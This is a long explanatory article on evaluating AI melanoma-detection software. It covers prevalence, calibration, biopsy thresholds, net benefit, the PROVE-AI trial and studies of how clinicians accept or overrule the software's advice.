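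*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a developer who divides all of a model's predicted risks by ten. The AUC would stay the same because the ranking of patients would not change. But a patient with a 40% risk of cancer would be told it was 4%, and might well decline a biopsy.

### How prevalence changes the meaning of a warning

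Positive predictive value, the share of flagged lesions that are cancers, depends on three numbers. The share of all lesions that are flagged cancers is sensitivity × prevalence. The share that are flagged but harmless is (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence). Therefore:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The table applies this to a model with 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity that examines 4,000 lesions in each of three places.

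| Prevalence | Cancers flagged | Harmless lesions flagged | Positive predictive value | Biopsies per cancer found, if doctors biopsy every flagged lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1,140 of 1,200 | 560 of 2,800 | 67% | 1.5 |
| 5% | 190 of 200 | 760 of 3,800 | 20% | 5 |
| 0.5% | 19 of 20 | 796 of 3,980 | 2.3% | 43 |

The top row resembles a test set with extra cancers added. The middle row is close to the urgent referral queue in England, where prevalence is 6%. The bottom row might describe healthy people checking their moles with an app, though nobody knows the exact prevalence in that group.

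The calculation is quicker with odds. The model flags 95% of cancers and 20% of harmless lesions, so a flag multiplies the odds of cancer by 95 ÷ 20, or 4.75. At a prevalence of 5%, the odds start at 1 to 19 and rise to 1 to 4, which is a probability of 20%.

Prevalence also rises as patients move through the system, because each doctor sends on the more suspicious lesions. MDedge reported on 707 patients referred by their doctors to a hospital dermatology practice in the United States. Melanomas made up about 3% of the suspicious lesions referred (one in 31.5) and 13% of those the dermatologists chose to biopsy (one in 7.5). If the model in the table examined all the referred lesions, about 13% of its warnings would be right, compared with 42% if it examined only those chosen for biopsy.

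The 42% figure is probably too optimistic. The formula treats sensitivity and specificity as fixed, but the harmless lesions that a dermatologist wants to biopsy are the ones that look most like melanoma, so a model will correctly classify fewer of them as benign than the formula assumes.

### Number needed to biopsy

Dermatologists already use a version of the last column in the table, called the number needed to biopsy. It is the number of biopsies divided by the number of melanomas they find, or the inverse of positive predictive value. *Meta-Analysis of Number Needed to Treat for Diagnosis of Melanoma* (Petty, Ackerson and colleagues, 2020) pooled 29 papers and found 22.6 biopsies per melanoma in primary care, 9.6 for dermatologists and 5.9 for specialists in pigmented lesions. The specialists may choose better which lesions to biopsy, but other doctors have already selected many of their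 patients, so some of the difference is due to higher melanoma prevalence. *Impact of Patient's Age and Physician's Professional Background* (Schreieder, Zenderowski and colleagues, 2024) found that the number is also lower in older patients.

Published figures for the number of biopsies per melanoma are hard to compare because researchers count different biopsies. *Evaluation of the Number-Needed-to-Biopsy Metric for the Diagnosis of Cutaneous Melanoma* (Nelson, Swetter and colleagues, 2019) reports values from 2.2 to 287. Melanomas made up an average of 4% of biopsies in studies that counted every kind of skin tumour, and 12% in studies that counted only lesions suspected of being melanoma. The choice of which biopsies to count can therefore change the figure from 25 biopsies per melanoma to about 8, even when clinicians are equally skilled.

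A doctor can have a low number needed to biopsy and still miss many melanomas. Suppose two doctors each see 20 melanomas. One biopsies 100 lesions and finds all 20, which is five biopsies per melanoma. The other biopsies only the 20 most obvious lesions and finds 10 melanomas, which is two biopsies per melanoma, but misses half the cancers. Marchetti, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Number needed to biopsy ratio and diagnostic accuracy for melanoma detection*, looked for this pattern in five reader studies. Readers with a higher positive predictive value, which means a lower number needed to biopsy, had higher specificity in all five studies. Their sensitivity was not higher in any of the studies, and it was lower in one. If software lowers a clinic's number needed to biopsy, someone still has to check that the clinic is finding as many melanomas as before.

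### Calibration and a change in prevalence

If the software's score were a true probability of cancer, a doctor could compare it directly with the risk at which a biopsy seems worthwhile. This requires the model to be calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, of 100 lesions that a well-calibrated model scores at 0.60, about 60 are cancers. *A Reproducible and Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Dermoscopic Image Analysis* (Pınar, Yağın and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that most published systems for dermoscopic images are overconfident, typically by 10 to 13 percentage points.

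A model that is well calibrated in one place can be badly calibrated in another just because cancer is rarer there. Suppose 30% of a model's training images showed cancer, and those it scored 0.60 included 60 cancers for every 40 harmless lesions. A clinic then uses the model on lesions of which only 2% are cancers, similar to the 1.8% in the 2020 ISIC training set. Cancers are 15 times rarer than in training (2% against 30%), and harmless lesions are 1.4 times as common (98% against 70%). For lesions that score 0.60, the 60 cancers become 4 and the 40 harmless lesions become 56, so the corrected score is 4 ÷ (4 + 56), or about 0.07.

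In general:

Corrected odds = odds from the score × (odds of cancer in the clinic ÷ odds of cancer in training)

Here that is 1.5 × (0.0204 ÷ 0.4286), or 0.071, which is again a probability of about 0.07.

The correction leaves the AUC unchanged because it does not alter the order of the lesions, but it can change whether a patient has a biopsy. If the clinic biopsies lesions with a risk of at least 10%, a doctor relying on the original score would biopsy the mole, while one relying on the corrected score would not.

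The correction assumes that both cancers and harmless lesions look the same in the clinic as they did in training, so it cannot help with an unfamiliar camera or with melanomas that are earlier and subtler than those in the training set. It also requires the prevalence that the model effectively learned, which may differ from the share of cancers in its training images. Developers often show a network the rarer diagnoses more often than they occur, so that it learns to recognize them. Moles make up 67% of the HAM10000 collection, but Pınar's team sampled its seven diagnoses about equally often in training, so only about 14% of the images shown to the network were of moles.

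The clinic must know its own prevalence as well. *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025) covers 30 medical classification tasks. Its researchers found that ignoring a change in prevalence could badly damage calibration and the choice of threshold, but that they could estimate the new prevalence accurately from images without diagnoses. A simple version of the idea starts from the share of lesions that the model flags:

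Estimated prevalence = [share flagged − (1 − specificity)] ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

At a true prevalence of 5%, the model in the first table flags 23.75% of lesions, and the formula gives (23.75 − 20) ÷ 75, or 5%. But if the model's specificity in the new clinic is 78% and the formula still assumes 80%, the model flags 25.65% and the estimate rises to 7.5%. When cancer is rare, a small error in the assumed false-positive rate causes a large error in the estimated prevalence. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) uses the 2020 ISIC data to consider how many labelled images researchers would need to detect a change of one percentage point in melanoma prevalence. It calls this an "intrinsically hard setting", even with models whose AUCs reach 0.83.

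Some popular recalibration methods do not account for prevalence. When Pınar and colleagues tested six networks on 15,172 images from Barcelona, the AUCs held at 0.80 to 0.84 while balanced accuracy fell by 25 percentage points. Recalibrating the networks by temperature scaling, which divides all of a network's raw outputs by the same constant, improved only two of the six. This is not surprising, because temperature scaling makes scores more or less extreme without adjusting them for changes in how common each diagnosis is.

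### Google's test of the adjustment

The best test of this kind of adjustment in dermatology comes from Google and Stanford. In *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025) tested software that ranks 419 skin conditions from up to six photographs and some medical history. The cases came from 22 clinics around San Francisco, mostly in primary care. An answer counted as correct if the software's top three diagnoses included the leading diagnosis of a panel of three dermatologists.

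The software was right in 83% of cases from sources like those it had trained on. At Stanford, it was right in 74% of cases photographed by clinicians and 71% of those photographed by patients. Skin infections were more common at Stanford than in the training set, and moles, eczema and acne were less common. When the researchers picked Stanford cases to match the training set's mix of conditions, accuracy rose to 84% for clinicians' photographs and 79% for patients', so the different mix explained most of the drop.

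They then tried several ways of adapting the software and tested each on the same 80% of the Stanford cases.

| Change to the software | Clinicians' photographs | Patients' photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6% | 69.7% |
| Scores recalibrated | 76.8% | 77.8% |
| Retrained with a random sample of Stanford cases | 74.2% | 77.1% |
| Retrained with Stanford cases chosen to favour conditions that were rare in training | 83.7% | 80.2% |
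| The same, with scores recalibrated | 85.3% | 83.1% |
| *Stanford dermatologists, for comparison* | 77.8% | 86.8% |

Recalibration gained four and eight percentage points without changing the network. It required few resources and did at least as well as retraining on a random sample of local cases. Retraining on carefully chosen new cases helped much more, probably because adjusting scores cannot make a network recognise a condition that was rare in its training data.

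Recalibration in principle needs only the expected mix of conditions, but Rikhye and colleagues fitted it on the other 20% of the Stanford cases, for which they had the panel's diagnoses. A clinic that copied the method would therefore need some diagnosed cases of its own. The reference standard was dermatologists' opinion, and most of the cases were rashes and infections. The study shows that adjusting for the local mix of conditions puts the right diagnosis higher on the list. It did not test whether 7 in 100 lesions with an adjusted cancer score of 0.07 are cancers, which a doctor deciding on a biopsy would need to know.

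### What a threshold says about harm

Even a perfectly calibrated probability does not tell a doctor whether to biopsy. That depends on how bad a missed melanoma is compared with a needless biopsy. Suppose a dermatologist considers it 19 times as bad. Among 20 lesions that each have a 5% risk, one will be a melanoma on average and 19 will not. Biopsying all 20 means 19 needless biopsies, and leaving them all means one missed melanoma, so the dermatologist should be indifferent. Above 5%, biopsy is the better choice. In general:

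Threshold ÷ (1 − threshold) = harm of a needless biopsy ÷ harm of a missed melanoma

A doctor's biopsy threshold is the melanoma risk of the least suspicious lesion that the doctor would biopsy. A doctor with a 10% threshold treats one missed melanoma as being as bad as 9 needless biopsies, and a doctor with a 2% threshold treats it as being as bad as 49. The number needed to biopsy is an average that includes the obvious melanomas, so a doctor with a 5% threshold should need fewer than 20 biopsies per melanoma found.

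Van Calster and colleagues argue that the threshold should come from medical reasoning of this kind. They object to the common practice of requiring a particular sensitivity, such as 90%, because the same requirement can imply very different thresholds. For example, a model with 95% sensitivity and 37% specificity clears 39 harmless lesions for every melanoma it misses if 16% of lesions are melanomas, but 363 if only 2% are. A doctor might reject the first trade-off and accept the second, even though the sensitivity is the same.

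Developers pick a target sensitivity and set the model's threshold to reach it, partly because this is easy to explain and can be done in advance on a public test set. The PROVE-AI study tested one such threshold on real patients.

### PROVE-AI

PROVE-AI (Marchetti, Cowen and colleagues, 2023) is one of the few prospective studies of melanoma software; a 2026 meta-analysis, *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* (Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues), covered 11. PROVE-AI tested ADAE, which won ISIC's 2020 competition, at Memorial Sloan Kettering's clinics in New York and New Jersey. The 435 patients had all agreed to a biopsy because a dermatologist wanted to rule out melanoma. Of their 603 lesions, 95 (16%) were melanomas.

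Each lesion went through the same steps:

1. The dermatologist estimated the probability of melanoma.
2. A member of the study team uploaded a dermoscopic image, and ADAE returned a score within a minute.
3. The dermatologist gave a new probability and said what they would do now if they could change the plan.
4. The biopsy went ahead whatever the answer, and a pathologist who did not know the score examined the tissue.

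ADAE had an AUC of 0.857 in the clinic and 0.854 on the lesions in the 2020 test set that had a biopsy result, so it ranked lesions as well in the clinic as on that part of the test set. On the whole test set, its AUC was 0.949. The difference between the two test figures comes from leaving out the lesions that nobody had biopsied, most of which were presumably easy to recognise as harmless, and not from new patients or cameras. The competition score therefore poorly predicted how ADAE would perform on lesions that worry a dermatologist.

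The dermatologists' first estimates had an AUC of 0.780, compared with 0.758 for lesion diameter alone. This comparison understates the dermatologists' skill because they had already used their judgment to choose the lesions. Once they had set aside those that looked harmless, they had less to go on when ranking the rest.

Before the study, the researchers had set ADAE's threshold so that it flagged 95% of the melanomas in the 2020 test set. In the clinic, it flagged 92 of 95 melanomas (96.8%), so its sensitivity was similar to that on the test set. It cleared 190 of the 508 lesions that were not melanomas (a specificity of 37.4%) and flagged the other 318. For lesions more than 6 mm across, like the mole on the woman's calf, specificity was only 17%.

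Whether those 318 false alarms matter depends on when the software is used. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review, warns that the workload would be substantial if a positive result led automatically to a biopsy. In this study, though, the dermatologists already planned to biopsy every lesion. If they had followed ADAE strictly, they would have done 410 biopsies instead of 603, and the number needed to biopsy would have fallen from 6.3 to 4.5. If a GP applied the same threshold to moles that nobody had planned to remove, the software could only add biopsies.

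The averages also hide large differences between dermatologists. Five of them enrolled 97% of the lesions.

| Dermatologist | Lesions | Melanomas | Biopsies per melanoma | ADAE's specificity | Non-melanomas the dermatologist would have spared | Melanomas the dermatologist would have left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 389 | 23 | 16.9 | 45% | 141 of 366 | 0 |
| 2 | 91 | 26 | 3.5 | 23% | 20 of 65 | 4 |
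| 3 | 56 | 29 | 1.9 | 0% | 0 of 27 | 0 |
| 4 | 28 | 0 | – | 21% | 8 of 28 | – |
| 5 | 22 | 11 | 2.0 | 9% | 0 of 11 | 0 |
| Six others | 17 | 6 | 2.8 | 27% | 2 of 11 | 0 |

ADAE's specificity ranged from 0% to 45% across dermatologists, even though the software and its threshold were the same for all of them. Differences in the lesions they chose probably explain most of this. More than half of dermatologist 3's lesions were melanomas, and the other 27 looked so much like melanoma that ADAE flagged every one. Dermatologist 1 enrolled many less suspicious lesions, and ADAE correctly ruled out melanoma in nearly half of the non-melanomas. The overall specificity of 37.4% mostly reflects dermatologist 1, who supplied 72% of the non-melanomas. In a clinic where doctors chose lesions as dermatologist 3 did, the same software would prevent almost no unnecessary biopsies.

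ADAE's score made the dermatologists better at ranking lesions, with their AUC rising from 0.780 to 0.816, but their calibration got worse. Their average estimate of the probability of melanoma rose from 20% to 24%, when the true share was 16%. The display may have contributed. It showed the lesion's position on a scale, surrounded by red and blue dots for melanomas and benign lesions from the 2020 competition, and the dermatologists had to estimate the probability of melanoma from that themselves.

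### Net benefit

After seeing the scores, the dermatologists said they would have spared 171 harmless lesions a biopsy and left 4 melanomas in place. Net benefit puts the two on one scale. It credits each cancer found and subtracts the needless biopsies, weighted by how bad a missed cancer is judged to be. Vickers and colleagues define it as:

Net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × w

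The weight w is threshold ÷ (1 − threshold). At a threshold of 5%, w is 1/19, so 19 needless biopsies cancel out the benefit of finding one melanoma.

The PROVE-AI researchers left 22 keratinocyte carcinomas (basal cell and squamous cell carcinomas) out of this analysis, since removing one is neither a needless biopsy nor a melanoma found. That leaves 581 lesions, of which 95 were melanomas and 486 were not. The formula is easier to follow with counts:

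- If the dermatologists biopsy everything, they find 95 melanomas and do 486 needless biopsies. Net benefit is (95 − 486 ÷ 19) ÷ 581, or 0.119.
- If they act on their revised decisions, they find 91 melanomas and do 315 needless biopsies. Net benefit is (91 − 315 ÷ 19) ÷ 581, or 0.128.

The difference of 0.009 is equivalent to finding nearly one extra melanoma per 100 lesions with no extra needless biopsies. A more natural way to express it is as biopsies avoided. The 4 missed melanomas count as 4 × 19, or 76, needless biopsies, and subtracting these from the 171 needless biopsies avoided leaves 95. Over 581 lesions, that is about 16 fewer needless biopsies per 100. The paper does not report this figure, but it follows from the paper's counts and agrees with the range of 15 to 20 that the researchers read off their graph.

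The result depends heavily on the exchange rate. The gain vanishes when one missed melanoma is as bad as 171 ÷ 4, or about 43, needless biopsies, which corresponds to a threshold of 2.3%. Beyond that point, it is better to biopsy everything. (The paper puts the crossover slightly further out, at about 49.)

Reasonable people could disagree about whether the exchange rate should be above or below 43 benign biopsies per melanoma. Vickers and colleagues note that a threshold below 2% or 3% would be hard to justify for prostate cancer but might be plausible for skin cancer, where a biopsy is a much smaller procedure. Petty and colleagues cite an estimate that the money saved by diagnosing one melanoma early would pay for 170 benign biopsies. At that rate, the revised decisions would clearly do harm. However, 49 of the 95 melanomas in the study were in situ and only two were at least 1 mm thick,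 so some of them might never have harmed the patient. A lower exchange rate may be right for such lesions.

However, all four melanomas that the dermatologists would not have biopsied were invasive. The dermatologists would have sent two of these patients to routine follow-up, monitored one lesion closely and tested one with an adhesive skin patch. The last two melanomas might have been diagnosed soon afterwards, so counting all four as missed is somewhat harsh. ADAE had flagged three of the four, so most of these errors came from overruling the software.

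Following ADAE's threshold strictly would have given a better result on these lesions than the dermatologists' decisions did. The threshold spared 190 non-melanomas, missed 3 melanomas and flagged all 22 keratinocyte carcinomas. If one missed melanoma counts as much as 19 needless biopsies, that is a net gain equivalent to about 23 fewer needless biopsies per 100 lesions, compared with 16 for the dermatologists. But the comparison depends on very few melanomas. The dermatologists missed 4 of 95, so their true miss rate could plausibly be from about 2 to 10 in 95. If they had missed 10, their net gain of 16 would have become a net loss of 3.

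The gain and the harm also varied between dermatologists. Dermatologist 1 accounts for 141 of the 171 spared lesions and none of the missed melanomas. Dermatologist 2 would have spared 20 lesions and missed all four melanomas, a clear loss if one missed melanoma counts as much as 19 spared lesions. An average over 11 dermatologists, most of whom contributed very few lesions, is weak evidence of what the next one would do.

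All these decisions were hypothetical, because every lesion was biopsied. A dermatologist who chose not to biopsy took no risk, and might have been more cautious if the mole had really been left in place. The researchers also asked dermatologists whether they would change their plans only after showing them the score. Some of the 171 spared lesions may therefore be due more to dermatologists reconsidering than to ADAE. To separate the two effects, the study would have needed dermatologists to reconsider their plans without seeing a score.

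## What clinicians do with the software's advice

A patient doesn't benefit from a correct warning if the doctor overrules it, as dermatologists in PROVE-AI would sometimes have done, and isn't harmed by a false alarm if the doctor ignores it. The accuracy of a doctor using software is therefore a different measure from the accuracy of either alone.

### Where a gain comes from

Suppose a doctor sorts 100 lesions into cancers and harmless lesions, then sees the software's answers and can change her own. Where the two agree, she has little reason to change. Where they disagree, one of them is right, and her accuracy depends on which answer she keeps:

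Gain = (cases where only the software is right × how often she accepts its advice there) − (cases where only she is right × how often she gives way there)

In this invented example, she accepts correct advice 60% of the time and gives way to wrong advice 39% of the time.

| | Familiar clinic | New clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 50 |
| Only the software right | 20 | 12 |
| Only the doctor right | 10 | 20 |
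| Both wrong | 10 | 18 |
| *Doctor alone* | 70 | 70 |
| *Software alone* | 80 | 62 |
| *Doctor with software* | 78.1 | 69.4 |

In the familiar clinic, the software's advice leads the clinician to correct 12 of her errors and abandon 3.9 right answers, a net gain of about 8. In the new clinic, the software is less accurate because the cameras and patients are different. She treats its advice in exactly the same way, but now corrects 7.2 errors and abandons 7.8 right answers, a net loss of 0.6.

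She also does slightly worse than the software in the familiar clinic, because she catches 6.1 of its errors but rejects 8 of its correct answers. If she always knew which answer to keep, she would get 90 right.

Maron, Utikal and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy*, measured each part of this formula. Twelve German dermatologists each classified 100 dermoscopic images as melanoma or mole. They later saw the same images again with their first answer, a network's answer and the network's confidence. On average, the network was right and the dermatologist wrong in 27% of cases, and the dermatologists accepted the network's answer in 46% of those. The dermatologist was right and the network wrong in 10% of cases, and the dermatologists switched to the wrong answer in 39% of those. The formula gives a gain of 8.5 percentage points, close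 to the actual rise in accuracy from 65.0% to 73.6%. The network alone scored 81.9%.

The 39% rate at which dermatologists dropped a correct diagnosis for the network's wrong one is based on few cases. Each dermatologist faced this choice about ten times and switched in about four, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 23% to 56%. The participants were also co-authors of the paper, and they knew that half the images showed melanomas.

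Still, these dermatologists were barely more willing to accept correct advice than wrong advice. They could have used the network's confidence to tell the two apart, because it averaged 65% when only the network was right and 33% when only the dermatologist was. They changed their answers only modestly more often when the network was confident.

Other doctors have responded very differently. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a web experiment among dermatologists, defines appropriate reliance as using advice in line with its accuracy. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, Liu (2026) re-analysed data from 223 participants with an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology, who each made 24 judgments, five of them with misleading advice. They accepted the software's advice only 10% of the time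 when they were wrong and it was right, but 15% of the time when they were right and it was wrong. At those rates, advice improves accuracy only if cases where only the software is right are more than about 1.5 times as common as cases where only the doctor is right.

The two studies used different tasks and software, so they cannot show why one group was so much more reluctant. But they do show that an acceptance rate measured in one group of doctors may not hold for another.

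### The average effect in reader studies

*Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* (Krakowski, Kim and colleagues, 2024) pooled ten studies of clinicians who diagnosed skin cancer with and without software.

| | Sensitivity alone | Sensitivity with software | Specificity alone | Specificity with software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All clinicians | 74.8% | 81.1% | 81.5% | 86.1% |
| Dermatologists | 81.8% | 86.5% | 79.2% | 87.2% |
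| Residents and interns | 77.8% | 85.4% | 80.1% | 87.6% |
| Other medical professionals | 66.3% | 79.3% | 70.1% | 80.9% |

Clinicians' sensitivity and specificity both rose with the software, so they became better at telling cancers from harmless lesions. Greater suspicion alone would have raised sensitivity but lowered specificity. The gains were largest among people without dermatology training, such as primary care doctors, nurse practitioners and medical students. With the software, they did about as well as residents without it, though the data for the two groups come from partly different studies.

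Specificity rose from 81.4% to 88.8% in studies where clinicians named a diagnosis, but only from 78.4% to 79.6% in studies where they sorted lesions into benign and malignant. The second task is closer to deciding whether to do a biopsy.

Based on the pooled figures, clinicians using software would find about 4 more cancers and raise 43 fewer false alarms among 1,000 urgent referrals with 60 cancers. But eight of the twelve studies in the review were experiments outside the clinic. In nine of the twelve, clinicians diagnosed the same cases first without software and then with it, so the second look may explain part of the gain.

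Newer software has produced larger gains. In *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave 41 clinicians the PanDerm model's probabilities for seven kinds of pigmented lesion. The clinicians' accuracy rose from 69% to 80%, with a gain of 17 percentage points for the least competent and 6 for the most competent.

PanDerm alone scored 81%, so the clinicians did not measurably improve on it. In a second experiment, 37 readers diagnosed photographs of 128 skin conditions, and dermatologists graded their leading diagnoses from 1 to 4. With PanDerm's help, the readers' average grade rose from 2.83 to 3.08, only about a third of the way to the 3.6 that PanDerm scored alone.

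Yan and colleagues say the clinicians were probably selective about the advice they accepted, and they consider this a balanced way to use it. That seems generous, because clinicians who selected well would have beaten the software. However, the clinicians had only stored images, which leave out much of what a doctor learns from examining a patient.

Another option is to have doctors and the software judge each case independently and combine their answers with a fixed rule, so that doctors never have to weigh the software's advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares this approach with giving people advice and concludes, in its title, that "independent aggregation boosts human-AI accuracy". The software cannot sway a doctor who has not seen its answer. The clinic still needs a rule for disagreements, and any rule that brings in a second doctor takes extra time.

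### How the advice is presented

*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) tested three ways of presenting the same network's output to 302 readers from 41 countries. The readers chose among seven diagnoses. When they saw a probability for each diagnosis, their accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%. It did not improve when they saw a single probability of malignancy or similar images with known diagnoses.

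The single probability likely failed because it does not show which of seven diagnoses is right. It might work better for deciding whether to biopsy, which has only two options. Readers spent about 16 seconds per case on the similar images, compared with 5 on the probabilities, and looked at fewer images as the test went on.

The order of the buttons can affect how doctors use the software's suggestion. *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024) tested 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care doctors, mostly on photographs of eight diseases that look like inflammation. After seeing the software's suggestion, the doctors could click a button to make it their leading diagnosis, add it to their list or ignore it. For half of them, the researchers reversed the order of the three buttons. Those doctors more often added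 the suggestion to the list without putting it first, and the accuracy of the dermatologists' leading diagnoses was 12 percentage points lower as a result. The software had raised dermatologists' accuracy by only 9 points, from 27% to 36%.

Many developers hope that explanations will help doctors recognise bad advice. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) showed 76 dermatologists 16 images each, half of them melanomas. The dermatologists first saw the images with only the software's diagnosis, then with an explanation that named the suspicious features and marked where they were. Their balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%.

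The difference is less than half an image per dermatologist. Thirty-four of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The explanations always came second, so practice could account for some of the difference.

The team also tracked the dermatologists' eyes and counted fixations, the points where the gaze rests. Without explanations, dermatologists made about 14 fixations per image when they agreed with the software and 20 when they disagreed. With explanations, they made 17 and 23. The dermatologists evidently examined disagreements more closely, but eye movements cannot show whether they were checking the software's answer or looking for a reason to accept it.

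Supporting evidence can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians written dermatology questions without images and a language model that cited its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

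The physicians also judged whether each citation supported the model's answer. In cases where the physician was right and the model was wrong, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no citation supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, so perhaps the physicians were already less sure of their answers in those 23 cases. But citations are supposed to help doctors catch the model's errors, and here they may have made doctors more likely to accept them.

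### Automation bias and experience

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. The clearest measurement of it in medical imaging comes from a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026. In the experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from new software. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

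In dermatology, Tschandl's team tested the effect of wrong advice by altering the network's probabilities to favour a randomly chosen wrong diagnosis. The readers' median gain of 9.5% became a loss of 6.3%, and readers at every level of experience did worse. *DermINO* (2025), which describes another foundation model, also reports that most readers improved with the model's help but tended to repeat its mistakes, in this case without deliberate tampering.

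Experience protects doctors partly by making them harder to persuade. In Tschandl's experiment, the least experienced readers changed 26% of their diagnoses, compared with 15% for the experts. Experts who were confident in a diagnosis gained nothing from the software, while those who were unsure gained 13 percentage points. Tschandl and colleagues suggest that confident experts should ignore the software. This rule is sensible for experts, who were usually right when they were confident, but it would be risky for beginners, whose confidence is less reliable.

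General practitioners, who would use the software to decide which patients to refer, may be especially likely to defer to its advice. In the pilot study *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, GPs placed high trust in assessments of skin lesions that they believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had invented the system. The researchers warn that a wrong result could lead a GP to treat a case as less urgent than it is.

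In Groh's experiment, doctors replaced a correct leading diagnosis with a wrong suggestion in fewer than 2% of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. This figure understates the problem because most of those doctors had no correct diagnosis to replace. If a dermatologist is right 27% of the time, 2 cases in 100 are about 7% of the cases where she could have made that switch. That is still far below the 39% in Maron's study, perhaps because Groh's doctors could add a suggestion to their list without dropping their own diagnosis.

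### Unequal gains across skin tones

Groh's team chose software that was about equally accurate on light and dark skin. Dermatologists and primary care doctors working without it were both about four percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. Both groups were more accurate overall when they used the software, but the gap widened by about five points among primary care doctors. There was no clear sign that it widened among dermatologists.

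Groh and colleagues suggest that generalists may not know which diagnoses they can rule out on dark skin, and so struggle to judge the software's suggestions. Testing the software alone would not have revealed that the same advice can help one group of patients more than another, because the difference comes from how doctors respond to it.

### When a real patient is at stake

A dermatologist may think a mole on a woman's calf might be a melanoma when the software gives it a low score. If the dermatologist is reading a stored image, trusting the software might lead to one wrong answer, but in the clinic it might lead to the woman's death. If the software raises a false alarm instead, the dermatologist can take a biopsy, a small procedure that will show whether the mole is a melanoma.

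Dermatologists seem more willing to let software raise their suspicion of cancer than lower it. *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* cites a study in which 76% of dermatologists said they would be more likely to biopsy a lesion that looked benign to them if software suggested it was malignant. If they suspected cancer and the software suggested a benign diagnosis, 73% said they would be no less likely to biopsy. Likewise, 72% of the changed answers in Maron's experiment went from benign to malignant.

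If doctors in practice act on the software's warnings but seldom on its reassurance, the software will lead to more biopsies and prevent few. Dermatologists in PROVE-AI were more willing to trust a reassuring score, but their decisions were hypothetical.

A busy clinic could also make doctors rely more on the software than readers did in these experiments. Most of the experiments required readers to give their own answer before they saw the software's. A doctor with a full waiting room might look at the score first and never form an independent opinion. Wrong advice was also common in some experiments, making up 12 of 40 suggestions in the mammography study and 5 of 24 in the study that Liu re-analysed. If software is wrong only once in a hundred cases, doctors might check it less carefully.

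Feedback is also slower in a clinic. The doctors in Groh's study learned the reference diagnosis after every image, and they seem to have used it to judge the software. The researchers gave some of them a version altered to be right more often. On images where both versions made the same suggestion, dermatologists with the more accurate version updated their diagnoses 47% of the time, compared with 40% for the others. In a clinic, the pathology report arrives after the decision, and a lesion that nobody removes has no report, so a doctor who wrongly accepts the software's reassurance may never find out.

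These differences do not all bias the results in the same direction, so a uniform adjustment up or down cannot correct reader studies. Their acceptance rates show that the software can mislead doctors, but not how often a particular system will do so in a particular clinic.

### Loss of skill

Doctors who rely on software might also become worse at diagnosing without it. In the formula, lost skill would turn cases where only the doctor is right into cases where both are wrong. The clinic might not notice, because the doctor would just agree with the software more often. But she would catch fewer of its errors and do worse on lesions the software cannot assess, such as the many ineligible for DERM.

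*How Indian Dermatologists are Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Practice* (2026) reports that 46.9% of respondents named loss of skill or over-reliance as a concern, with almost no difference between those who used AI and those who did not. A survey of this kind cannot show whether dermatologists are losing skill.

*Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence about loss of skill only in colonoscopy. After doctors began using software that highlights possible growths, their detection rate in examinations without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. A fall of that size would matter to patients if the software caused it, but the study compared two periods without assigning doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload could also explain the result. The study is weak evidence that dermatologists' skills will decline, but a good reason to measure their unaided accuracy before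 and after a clinic introduces software.

Software might also improve doctors' skills. Tschandl's team found that their network relied more on the skin around the lesion for actinic keratoses than for other diagnoses. This makes medical sense because long-term sun damage causes these lesions and also shows in the surrounding skin. The team taught medical students to look for this damage, and the students' accuracy on pigmented actinic keratoses rose from 32.5% to 47.3%.

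## What separates decision support from diagnosis

In the experiments on advice, the software made a suggestion and a doctor decided. Products in use leave different amounts of the decision to the doctor, even when their networks are much the same. Suppose a network gives the mole on the woman's calf a score of 0.70 for an ordinary mole, 0.18 for a seborrhoeic keratosis and 0.12 for melanoma. A developer could build four different products from those three scores.

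| Output | What it would be for this mole | What the developer needs to show |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score | 12% risk of melanoma | About 12 in 100 lesions with this score in this clinic are melanomas |
| Ranked list of diagnoses | Ordinary mole, seborrhoeic keratosis, melanoma | The right diagnosis is usually near the top, even for diseases that were rare in training |
| Management recommendation | Biopsy, if the threshold is 5% | Doctors who receive the advice make better decisions, counting both missed cancers and needless biopsies |
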